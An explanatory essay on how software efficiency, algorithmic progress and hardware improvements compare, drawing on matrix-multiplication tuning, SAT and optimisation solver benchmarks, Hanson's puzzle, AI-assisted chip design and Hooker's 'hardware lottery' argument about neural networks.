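Whether software behaves like a gas depends on how one measures its size. Myhrvold reported that the code of Windows NT was growing by 34 per cent a year and that of web browsers was more than tripling each year. Windows had quadrupled in lines of code in the three years between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95. Soon after the talk, however, growth fell far behind Moore's law. Windows Vista had 1.46 times as many lines as Windows XP, released about five years earlier. At the pace of Moore's law it would have had 5.7 times as many, and at Myhrvold's rate for Windows NT, 4.3 times as many. Larus found a similar pattern in Linux.

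The hardware that Microsoft recommended for Windows fits the first two laws. Between Windows 3.1 and Vista, the recommended processor speed and memory grew at roughly the rate of Moore's law, and disk space grew faster. Larus suggests that this growth reflected a balance between developers, who wanted to raise the requirements, and the marketing department, which wanted to keep them low so that more people could buy the product. These figures are not evidence for or against the third law, but VisiCalc is a good example of it because it gave businesses a reason to buy the Apple II.

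Larus's measurements suggest that a simple task got faster on newer machines, contrary to a literal reading of Wirth's law, which says the same task takes longer on each new generation. Moving "Hello World" from a C++ console to a C# window increased the computation it needed about 46-fold. Measured processor performance rose about 660-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Core 2 Duo of 2006. The Core 2 Duo would therefore run the C# version in about a fourteenth of the time the 80386 would have needed for the C++ version.

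The law is more plausible as a description of what using a computer feels like. Much of the waiting in 2008 came from disks, whose access times had improved far more slowly than processor speeds. A faster processor did little for a program that spent most of its time waiting for files.

### Multiplying two matrices

Leiserson and colleagues showed in 2020 how far a simple program can fall short of what its machine can do. Their example is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every entry in the result is the sum of 4,096 products, so the task takes about 137 billion FLOP.

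In *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024), one of them, Tao Schardl, gives a version of the experiment from an MIT course. The machine is a rented server with 18 cores and a peak speed of 836 billion FLOP/s. At that speed, the task would take 0.16 seconds. Each row below adds one change to the previous row.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over the row above | What the step exploits |
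|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,041.67 | | Almost nothing: a program called an interpreter works through every statement afresh |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | Translation of often-repeated code into machine instructions during the run |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | Translation of the whole program before the run |
| Two loops swapped | 177.68 | 6.5 | The cache, by using numbers that sit side by side in memory |
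| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.63 | 3.3 | The compiler's ability to produce more efficient instructions |
| Loop split across cores | 3.04 | 18.0 | All 18 cores |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | The cache again, by reusing numbers before they leave it |
| Compiler set to use vector units | 0.70 | 1.9 | Circuits that do the same operation on several numbers at once |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | The same circuits, more fully |

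The total gain is about 53,000-fold, from nearly six hours to under half a second.

Swapping the loops speeds up the program because memory delivers data in blocks of 64 bytes, which hold eight neighbouring numbers. The original program reads down a column of the second matrix, so it uses only one number from a block before moving to another. The new order reads along a row and uses all eight, which cut the share of memory accesses that missed the cache from 7.7 to 1.0 per cent. The order of the loops doesn't change the answer, but the slowest order took 17 times as long as the fastest.

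Dividing the matrices into blocks reduces memory traffic further. The simple method makes about 16.8 million memory accesses to compute one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes only about 530,000 accesses.

Every version does the same arithmetic, so none of the speedup is algorithmic progress in the sense of reaching the result with fewer FLOP. The programmers raised the program's speed from less than 0.001 per cent of the machine's peak in plain Python to 42 per cent in the final version. The gap between plain Python and the peak widened over the years, though programmers became no more careless. A plain Python program uses one core and no vector units, so it fell further behind each time manufacturers added cores or widened the vector units.

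The example exaggerates how slow ordinary software is. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from a project that makes a faster version of Python, calls it a problem for which Python is "completely unsuited". In practice, a Python programmer would call a library written in a faster language. Intel's library did the multiplication in 0.41 seconds, without its users having to take any of the steps in the table. Emery Berger, a computer scientist writing for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, agrees that such libraries help a great deal, but adds that the slowdown returns whenever the program's own logic and data are in Python, where an integer takes 24 bytes instead of 4.

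Berger also notes that Python, JavaScript and PHP date from the early to mid-1990s, when it seemed processors would keep getting faster forever. Their designers aimed for ease of use rather than speed.

### When programs stopped speeding up by themselves

Once voltages stopped falling, manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds as before, and from 2004 they used the extra transistors to add cores. In 2009 Larus cited optimistic estimates that the speed of a single core would grow by 10 to 15 per cent a year. At that rate, an unchanged program would become 2.6 to 4 times as fast in ten years, compared with 41 times as fast at the old rate of about 45 per cent a year.

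To gain more, programmers had to divide the work among cores. The limit on what this can achieve is Amdahl's law, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one core, and that a fraction s of its work has to run in sequence. The other part, 1 − s, divides evenly among n cores. The sequential part still takes s, and the parallel part now takes (1 − s)/n, so

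speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

If a program runs for 100 minutes, 5 of them sequential, 18 cores cut the other 95 minutes to 5.3. The program then finishes in 10.3 minutes, a speed-up of 9.7, which is little more than half the 18-fold increase in calculating power. With 36 cores the speed-up is 13.1, and it stays below 20 with any number of cores. Matrix multiplication ran nearly 18 times faster on 18 cores because almost none of its work was sequential. Schardl warns that such gains are rarely so easy to get.

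Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. If people use a bigger machine for a bigger task, the parallel part often grows while the sequential part stays much the same, so the extra cores are more useful. This is what usually happens in AI and scientific computing, but not in a word processor, where most tasks are small and involve many short steps that depend on one another. Larus points out that a new feature benefits from several cores only if it keeps a processor busy for a significant time, which rules out most small improvements.

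The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) attributes the end of the "easy" multicore era to Amdahl's law. Parallel programs also need more upkeep. Kathy Yelick of the University of California, Berkeley, told Larus's colleagues that in scientific computing, each tenfold increase in the number of cores required a major redesign and rewrite.

Server software could use additional cores more easily. Requests to a website are mostly independent, so each can run on its own core as an ordinary sequential program. Each doubling of the cores on a chip halved the number of machines a company needed to serve the same number of users. Larus expected this to push software from personal computers onto servers. The company that runs the servers benefits first, through lower costs, while a single request may take as long as before.

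### Waste or a sensible purchase

Larus's evidence supports two views of this slack, the gap between a program's speed and the speed it could reach on the same machine.

One explanation is waste. In a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Neil Thompson argue that programmers took shortcuts because Moore's law made up for them, and that small losses compound. For example, a programmer might build a tool that recognises "yes" and "no" by adapting one that recognises thousands of words. If each such shortcut is 80 per cent as efficient as custom code, a program with 20 layers of them runs at about 1 per cent of the possible speed, even if no single shortcut was a bad decision. Larus adds that in a large team, nobody can easily see how their own part affects the speed of the whole.

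The other view is that companies got something in return for the speed. Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of a course on fast software, calls performance the "currency of computing", which programmers exchange for security, reliability, clarity and other properties they value more. Larus thinks that no team could write today's software by the handcrafted methods that suited machines with 4 kilobytes of memory. Before 2004, tuning was often not worth the effort even when speed mattered. Processors were getting 45 per cent faster each year, so a programmer who spent months doubling a program's speed gained only what new processors would have delivered in under two years. Leiserson said in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare that for many years there was little point in working hard on performance.

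Which view is right depends largely on how often a program runs. Suppose the server costs $2 an hour and a programmer $100 an hour. A single run of the plain Python version costs about $12, which pays for seven minutes of the programmer's time, so the slow version makes sense for anyone who needs the answer once. A thousand runs cost nearly $12,000, which pays for almost three weeks of work on a faster version. Large firms therefore tune the code they run most. Berger estimates that Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others have put probably millions of hours into making JavaScript fast. According to the same guest post, even small improvements bring Google and Amazon large savings because their data centres are so big.

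This argument is weaker when the company that writes the program doesn't pay for running it. Suppose a month of tuning would save each of a million users one second a day. That is about 278 hours saved on the first day, more than the programmer spent. But the company benefits only if the faster program sells better, so it may well leave the program slow. Some slack also takes very little work to remove. In the matrix example, swapping two loops and switching on the compiler's optimisation together gave a 21-fold speedup, and someone who knew what to do could make both changes in a few minutes. Leaving them out seems to have no benefit, except perhaps saving the time it takes to learn them.

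Most of the extra speed was probably put to good use. The largest increases in computing demand that Larus could identify came from windows, colour and finer printing, and the slowdown from newer languages was modest by comparison. The waste is concentrated in widely used programs whose users bear the consequences. AI coding tools should make tuning worthwhile in more cases by lowering the cost of programming, but this also makes it cheaper to add features and layers, so the tools could increase inefficiency as easily as reduce it.

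### Whether hardware limits ordinary software now

New chips no longer speed up slow programs as much as they used to. Chen points out that Intel took five years, from 2014 to 2019, to make a manufacturing advance that used to take two, and concludes that applications will no longer get faster without work by their developers. TSMC's roadmap doesn't show a return to the old pace, and the rapid gains in price-performance are in AI chips, which do little for a sequential program on a laptop.

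If ordinary programs have slack, however, programmers can speed them up without new hardware. The feasibility claim (that hardware decides whether a program can run at all) is therefore weak for most of these programs today, since one that runs too slowly can often run several times faster on the same machine after more work. The cost claim still holds, because a faster server speeds up even an inefficient program, and a company may find it cheaper than paying programmers for a rewrite.

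How much faster the typical program could run is much less certain. The 53,000-fold gain is near the upper end, for a task that was almost entirely parallel arithmetic. Berger reports that PyPy often makes ordinary Python programs only about twice as fast. The print spooler example suggests that some apparent slack is work users want done, such as printing in colour. Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson, who favour tuning, concede that its gains will be uneven and that a company may not know how large they are until it has paid for the work.

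Memory could be the tighter limit. Larus's C# program used about five times as much memory as the same program in C, and Python's integers take six times as much as they need. That mattered little while memory was getting cheaper, but it matters more in 2026 because shortages are raising the prices of phones and PCs. Companies that want to keep customers on older machines now have a stronger reason to write programs that use less memory.

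AI developers have much less of this slack. Training a model is largely matrix multiplication, and developers pay for the machines themselves, so they have every reason to tune the code. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs reach 40 per cent of peak, close to the 42 per cent that the best version in the table reached. Even perfect tuning would therefore make such a run only about 2.5 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from more compute, better chips or methods that need fewer FLOP.

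## Whether better algorithms or faster machines did more

A better algorithm can save far more work than tuning, which speeds up a program without changing its algorithm. For many tasks, both algorithms and computers have improved for decades. To find out which did more, researchers can run old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one.

### Old programs on a new computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). The task in SAT is to find true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true, or to show that there are none. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and the formulas engineers use to check chip designs can be much longer.

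Programs called SAT solvers avoid trying every combination of values. In the early 1990s, the main method was to give one variable a value, work out what this forced other variables to be, and go back to an earlier choice if there was a contradiction. Clause learning, which became standard in the late 1990s, also works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a rule that excludes that combination, so the search doesn't reach the same dead end again.

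The old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one had an Intel Xeon running at up to 3 gigahertz, which the group's university bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory to solve each of 200 problems. The table shows how many each one solved.

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
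| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer each solved 77 to 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer each solved 71 to 93. The new solver solved more problems in eight of the nine pairings of a new solver with an old one. But the two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one of a group's three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms did at least as much as hardware.

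The two gains also reinforce each other. On average, an old solver on the old computer solved 53 problems. The new computer alone raised this to 80, and the new solvers alone raised it to 94. Adding these gains would give about 121 and multiplying them would give 142, but the new solvers on the new computer solved 191. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on whether the computer or the solvers are upgraded first, since the new computer added 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones.

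Part of the explanation may be that programmers wrote the new solvers for new machines. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 computer and the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. The choice of problems may also matter. Many were of middling difficulty, and a modest gain in speed can bring many such problems within the time limit at once. So the result doesn't show that the combined speedup from hardware and algorithms exceeds the product of the separate speedups.

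Faster hardware helps a poor method much less than a good one. Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style, without tricks for particular machines, and Fichte and colleagues ran these too. Knuth's simplest solver, which only backtracks, solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one. His solver with clause learning solved 31 and 98. The simplest solver's lack of improvement is to be expected if its work doubles with each extra variable, because a machine 20 times as fast then handles only about four more variables in the same time.

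Fichte and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for other solvers or other sets of problems, and some of their choices favoured one side:

- They left out very large modern problems, which would not have fit on the old computer, and solvers that use several cores. Both choices probably understate the gain from hardware.
- They also left out some older solvers that solved fewer than 20 problems even on the new computer, which makes the old software look better.
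- Developers have often used this set of problems to tune solvers, which probably favours the newer ones.
- Both computers ran recent operating systems and compilers, so the old machine benefited from 20 years of other people's software.

The draw is therefore a rough one.

### Planning and scheduling software

Companies have paid for better optimisation software since the 1950s, so its history is well recorded. In a linear program, the user chooses quantities, such as how much of each crude oil to refine, to minimise a cost within a set of limits. Mixed-integer programs are much harder because some quantities, such as the number of warehouses to open, must be whole numbers. A solver typically works through a branching tree of choices and solves a linear program at each step.

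Robert Bixby, a developer of optimization software, compared successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made solving linear programs about 3,300 times as fast and machines became 1,600 times as fast, for a combined gain of about 5.3 million-fold. For mixed-integer programs, he ran 12 versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real problems using identical computers, and found that software alone had brought a 29,000-fold gain by 2007. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the gain for mixed-integer programs at 780,000-fold from software between 1991 and 2015 and 570,000-fold from hardware over nearly the same period, or about 450 billion-fold in all.

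Bixby's history also shows that hardware limited progress at some times and software at others. The IBM 7094 of the 1960s had only tape storage, so solvers had to follow each branch of the search tree to the bottom before trying another. Around 1970, the IBM 360 let developers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. After that, the basic mixed-integer algorithms in commercial software barely changed until the late 1990s, although researchers kept publishing relevant theory. In 1998 the CPLEX developers set out to include as many of these ideas as possible, and the new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Faster computers may have made some of the ideas more useful by then, but much of the gain could have come earlier if someone had written the code.

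Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, made a similar comparison for the following period. To measure hardware alone, they ran an old program on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor, which was about 20 times as fast. To measure software alone, they ran old and new solvers on the modern processor. On problems that both could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. Hardware and software together therefore gave speedups of about 180-fold and 1,000-fold.

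The 50-fold figure leaves out the most important change. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day, even on the modern processor. The new solvers solved them in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Any speedup that included these problems would depend heavily on the time limit. If Koch and colleagues had counted each unsolved problem as taking the full time allowed, the gain would have been 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a one-day limit.

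Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day, so a machine 12 times as fast would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. For linear programs, by contrast, the old software could solve nearly everything the new software could, given enough time and memory.

Some of the 50-fold gain arguably came from hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight cores while the old ones mostly used one. The benchmarks also probably make recent software look better than it would on a random sample of problems, because benchmark makers tend to collect problems that are hard for the solvers of their day, and developers then tune their programs on those problems.

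### Six fields and 113 families of algorithms

SAT and optimisation might be unusual. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects evidence on SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes optimisation) and machine learning. In many of these, algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains on a logarithmic scale, so a 1,000-fold hardware gain would correspond to an algorithmic gain of about 30-fold to 1,000-fold.

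The evidence behind this range is uneven. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware seems to explain about half of that, though the estimates are very noisy. For factoring, Grace couldn't separate the two, since the record numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year while the computing power used to factor them grew 10,000-fold. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more funding, which probably picked fast-improving cases. In SAT competitions, where organisers fix the problems and the hardware in advance, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* gives the overall estimate "with low confidence".

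Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this selection by starting from textbooks. They took 113 problems, such as sorting a list, that at least one of 57 textbooks treated as important, and traced every improvement in the methods for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They then compared the yearly gain of each family, their term for the methods for one problem, with the growth in a standard measure of processor speed.

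| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1 million items | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 billion items | 43 per cent | 28 per cent |

Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. In some cases the first method may already have been the best possible. But 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

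Problem size matters because a faster chip speeds up every calculation by about the same factor, whereas a better algorithm often saves more as the problem grows. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes about n × log₂ n. The gain is the first number divided by the second, or n ÷ log₂ n:

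| Items | Steps with the simple method | Steps with merge sort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million-fold |

If the change had taken 40 years, it would amount to an improvement of 12 per cent a year for the short list and 54 per cent a year for the long one. The same invention would therefore bring slower gains than Moore's law to a user with the short list and faster gains to a user with the long one.

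The largest gains come when the number of steps stops growing exponentially with the size of the problem, n. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A thief could try every combination on a lock with four dials, but not on one with 50. A method whose steps grow only as n² or n³ can make such a problem easy, and no realistic improvement in chips could do the same.

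Sherry and Thompson count only the guaranteed number of steps in the worst case and ignore constant multipliers. They checked the multipliers for 65 per cent of the families and found that including them hardly changed the result. But their measure excludes approximate methods, memory savings, and ways to spread work over more cores. It also does not count replacing one exponential method with another. Clause learning is still exponential in the worst case, so the jump from 4 problems to 98 with Knuth's solvers would not count. The share of problems with large practical gains may therefore be higher than they found, at least where good approximate answers are enough.

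### Hanson's puzzle

Robin Hanson, an economist who had read a draft of Grace's study, thought the similar growth rates needed an explanation. Large companies make chips with huge, coordinated research budgets, whereas many small groups work on algorithms, each on its own problem. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he considered four possible common causes:

- **Both are digital.** Digital technologies allow exact reasoning, which may make them improve faster. Hanson objects that many other digital technologies haven't improved nearly as fast.
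- **Both depend on software tools.** Chip designers and algorithm researchers both work with software, so better tools could help both. He notes that people in these fields don't usually give the tools much credit.
- **Algorithms drive hardware.** New algorithms may be what makes each generation of chips possible. He had not heard this from people who know the industry.
- **Hardware drives algorithms.** There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore on slow machines. Faster machines let researchers try more of them, and some turn out to work.

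Hanson found the last explanation the most plausible. He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithms but can't use them profitably until machines are powerful enough. Suppose one method takes n² steps and another takes 1,000 × n. On a machine that can do 10,000 steps in the time available, the first method handles 100 items and the second only 10. On a machine 100 times as fast, both handle 1,000. If speed increases another 100 times, the first handles 10,000 and the second 100,000. The second method becomes better only because the hardware improved. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly suggested that we have better algorithms now "entirely because we finally need them". Sherry and Thompson's results fit this variant well, because the gains from algorithms grow with the size of the problem and faster computers let people attempt bigger problems.

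Their results also make the similar rates of algorithmic and hardware progress in Grace's fields less puzzling. Of the 113 algorithm families, some improved much faster than hardware, and nearly half improved little or not at all. The similarity may partly reflect which fields people had measured.

Hanson's preferred explanation makes two predictions. The first is that progress on single-processor algorithms should have slowed when progress on single processors did, while parallel algorithms should have kept improving at the old pace. Linear programming fits this quite well. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, about when single processors stalled, and that nobody had managed to run the oldest of them, the simplex method, efficiently in parallel. When Koch and colleagues ran their tests, no leading solver used GPUs. Researchers have since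 developed linear-programming methods that suit GPUs, such as *cuPDLPx* (2025), and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the effective use of GPUs among the continuing sources of progress.

The evidence from mixed-integer programming is harder to interpret. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, or about 90 per cent a year. Koch and colleagues report a 50-fold gain between 2001 and 2020, or only 22 per cent a year. The lower figure leaves out every problem that the old solvers failed to solve, so much of the difference may come from how the gains were measured rather than from the slowdown Hanson predicted. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware gains had mostly stopped while the solvers were still "going strong".

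SAT solving is evidence against the prediction. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a test of the best, median and worst solvers from each competition between 2016 and 2020 on the same 400 problems and the same hardware. The median solver of 2019 beat the best solver of every earlier year, and the median solver of 2020 was almost as good as the best of 2019. Ordinary, sequential solvers were still improving more than ten years after growth in single-processor speed slowed. But there is no comparable series from the 1990s, so their progress may still have slowed.

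Parallel SAT solvers solve more problems than sequential ones, but adding cores brings sharply diminishing returns. KIT (2026), the German university whose researchers developed the Mallob solver, reports that the winner of the sequential track at the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. Mallob solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds each on 800 cores. The 800-core run was allowed five times as much processor time per problem as the 32-core run and solved one more problem. The runner-up on 32 cores solved 282, so the choice of solver mattered more than the extra 768 cores.

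Hanson's second prediction is that algorithms will improve more slowly when parallel hardware does. That can't be tested yet, because parallel hardware, especially AI chips, is still improving quickly.

A more direct test is to give researchers far more computing power and see whether they produce better algorithms. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this test, with AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle they planned a change, edited the code, and tested the new solver on a cluster of 800 processor nodes. After about 50 cycles, their solvers overtook the winner of the 2025 competition on the 2024 problems, and the agents stopped after 70 cycles. On the 2025 problems, which the agents had never used, their best solver solved 347 and that year's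 winner solved 334.

This supports Hanson's view that there are many untried ideas and that more computing power helps find the good ones. Most of the ideas in the final solver probably still came from people, since the agents built on decades of published code. Yu and colleagues found that agents without an initial set of human-written rules did consistently worse. They didn't run the experiment on a smaller cluster, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the 800 nodes.

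### Software that designs chips

Hanson gave little weight to the idea that algorithms drive hardware, but chip designers depend heavily on software. A commenter on his post, whose former colleague worked on chip-design programs, pointed out that modern chips have far too many parts for people to arrange or inspect by hand. Programs lay out the circuits, prepare the masks (the stencils for printing them on silicon), and search images of finished chips for defects. Engineers also use SAT solvers to check that a design does what it should, so better solvers help them design the processors that solvers run on. Another commenter replied that design software could already handle much smaller transistors, and that the industry was waiting for physicists and chemists to find a way to print them.

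AI now does some of the work of designing chips. Google's AlphaChip arranges a chip's components in hours, while human teams need months or more. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Google used it in four generations of its own AI chips. One of its layouts placed components in a ring, which surprised engineers but proved better than the conventional design. Two of AlphaChip's developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to optimise a whole chip at once and eventually to design one in a week. Goldie argues that it would then make sense to design special chips for uses for which they aren't worthwhile today.

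Established suppliers of chip design software such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens also offer AI agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the suppliers mean different things by "autonomous" and that their agents all rely on older tools. Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles* reports that Empyrean, a Chinese company, says an agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. The logic of Amdahl's law applies here too. If layout took a quarter of the design time, for example, making it four times faster would shorten the project by only 19 per cent.

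OpenAI says its models helped it and Broadcom take Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, from initial design to final manufacturing plans in nine months. Goldie says a new chip usually takes six months to two years, so nine months is fast but within the usual range. It is unclear how long the project would have taken without AI.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that designed a chip in 80 hours, from concept to layout. The chip runs TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's running record of the text. An earlier version of the system, from about December 2025, needed very precise instructions and had trouble reasoning about a chip's overall structure and signal timing.

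Better design gets more calculation out of each transistor, but it does less to reduce manufacturing costs. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts a set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million, and a design mistake can mean paying for new ones. For a specialised chip that sells 10,000 copies, the masks alone would cost more than $3,000 per chip, however quickly an AI system designed it. Cheaper design will therefore probably help most with chips that sell in large numbers or can use older, cheaper manufacturing processes.

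## How available hardware decides which ideas succeed

The SAT solver that solved the most problems on the 2019 computer was the weakest of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer, so which method looks best can depend on the machine. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the same has happened in whole fields of research. In a hardware lottery, an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

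### The argument

Hooker's reasoning has five steps:

1. Researchers judge ideas by results, and a result depends on the idea, the code and the machine together.
2. One bad fit can spoil the result. Hooker compares ideas to the marriages in *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right and fail if any one of them goes wrong.
3. Researchers can rarely change the machine, and most machine learning researchers pay it little attention. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop.
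4. Manufacturers design chips for uses that already have a market. For decades they also had little reason to specialise, because the next general-purpose processor would soon catch up with a special one.
5. Researchers therefore abandon some good ideas that ran badly on the machines of their day.

The second step is too strong. Most ideas that suit the hardware poorly still run, but slowly, so the damage depends on how poor the fit is. The third step no longer applies to firms such as Google and OpenAI, which develop their own chips, but it still applies to almost everyone else.

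The claim also depends on what "better" means. If one method gives slightly better answers than another but costs a hundred times as much to run, choosing the cheaper one is not a mistake. The claim is most interesting when "better" means that the idea would win if each competing idea ran on hardware that suited it.

### Neural networks before GPUs

The main example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and passes the results to the next layer. A training program compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly.

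Hooker dates this method, backpropagation, to 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image, appeared in 1982. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. The main methods existed by then, but deep networks, which have many layers, became widely accepted only after about 2012.

Hooker mainly blames the processors. A CPU exchanges data with its memory over a single channel, and multiplying large matrices keeps that channel busy. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take up 4 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Caches in the 1990s usually held less than a megabyte, so the processor had to keep fetching the weights from memory. Memory traffic was probably only part of the problem, because programmers can reduce it by working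 in blocks, as in the matrix example. CPUs also had few arithmetic units, so they would have been slow even with all the data in cache.

In essays in the 1980s, some researchers argued that neural networks required massively parallel machines. But most of the parallel machines that were built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programming, which was then the main approach to AI. The Connection Machine's manufacturer went bankrupt after American military research funding dried up. A few promising chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s, but every new version needed custom silicon, and there were too few customers to pay for it.

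Video games provided the customers. In the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, whose development gamers had largely paid for.

Hooker illustrates the gain from GPUs with two systems. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. These counts exaggerate the difference, since a GPU contains far more arithmetic units than a CPU core, and the second team also wrote software to suit its machines. Still, a university laboratory that could hardly have afforded 16,000 CPU cores could afford four GPUs.

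The Google system also shows that enough CPUs could train such a network, so by 2012 the obstacle was cost rather than feasibility. Few people could afford to test large networks, which left most researchers with little evidence that they worked.

### Data, software and new methods

Data and software improved along with hardware. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which deep networks made their most famous gains, appeared only in 2009. A large network trained on a few thousand pictures tends to memorise them, so GPUs alone might not have been enough. Better software also helped. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to write. Libraries designed for neural networks, such as Torch, spread only in the 2000s.

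A 2010 experiment helps to separate these causes. Dan Cireşan and colleagues set a record on a standard collection of handwritten digits using ordinary backpropagation, a large network and a GPU. The digits dated from the 1990s, though the group added distorted copies of them. For this task, faster hardware was enough to make an old method the best available.

Machine translation is a second case, and large datasets were available early. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och presented a system based on counts of short word sequences and trained on more than a trillion words. Researchers had proposed a neural design for translation in 1997, and others put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but neither idea caught on for many years. Researchers with GPUs revived the 1997 design in 2013. Within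 about two years, neural systems dominated the annual translation contests, and Google switched to them in 2016.

Google already had a trillion words of text in 2005, so a shortage of text can hardly explain why neural language models took so long to succeed. New methods also mattered. One was attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant parts of a text. Researchers added it to translation systems in 2015, after GPUs had made neural translation practical, so hardware may have hastened this idea too. Saphra and colleagues point out, however, that machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because too little text exists in them.

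Hardware was therefore probably the main cause of the delay, though a lack of data was also important for photographs. But this history is weak evidence of how often good ideas fail. Neural networks are a famous case because they eventually got suitable machines and succeeded. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Babbage's engine and capsule networks

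Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in 1837, but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. The design included memory and conditional branching (choosing the next step according to a result), which engineers had to rediscover about a century later. The available hardware made the idea infeasible, but no rival idea won in its place, so this is a poor example of a hardware lottery. The delay may still have done lasting harm, because modern computers did not develop continuously from Babbage's work.

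Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, fit Hooker's argument better. Ordinary convolutional networks have trouble recognising rotated objects and keep little information about how an object's parts fit together. A capsule network groups its calculations into units that represent parts of an object, and these units "vote" on which larger object they belong to. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips), because those chips and their software are heavily optimised for matrix multiplication.

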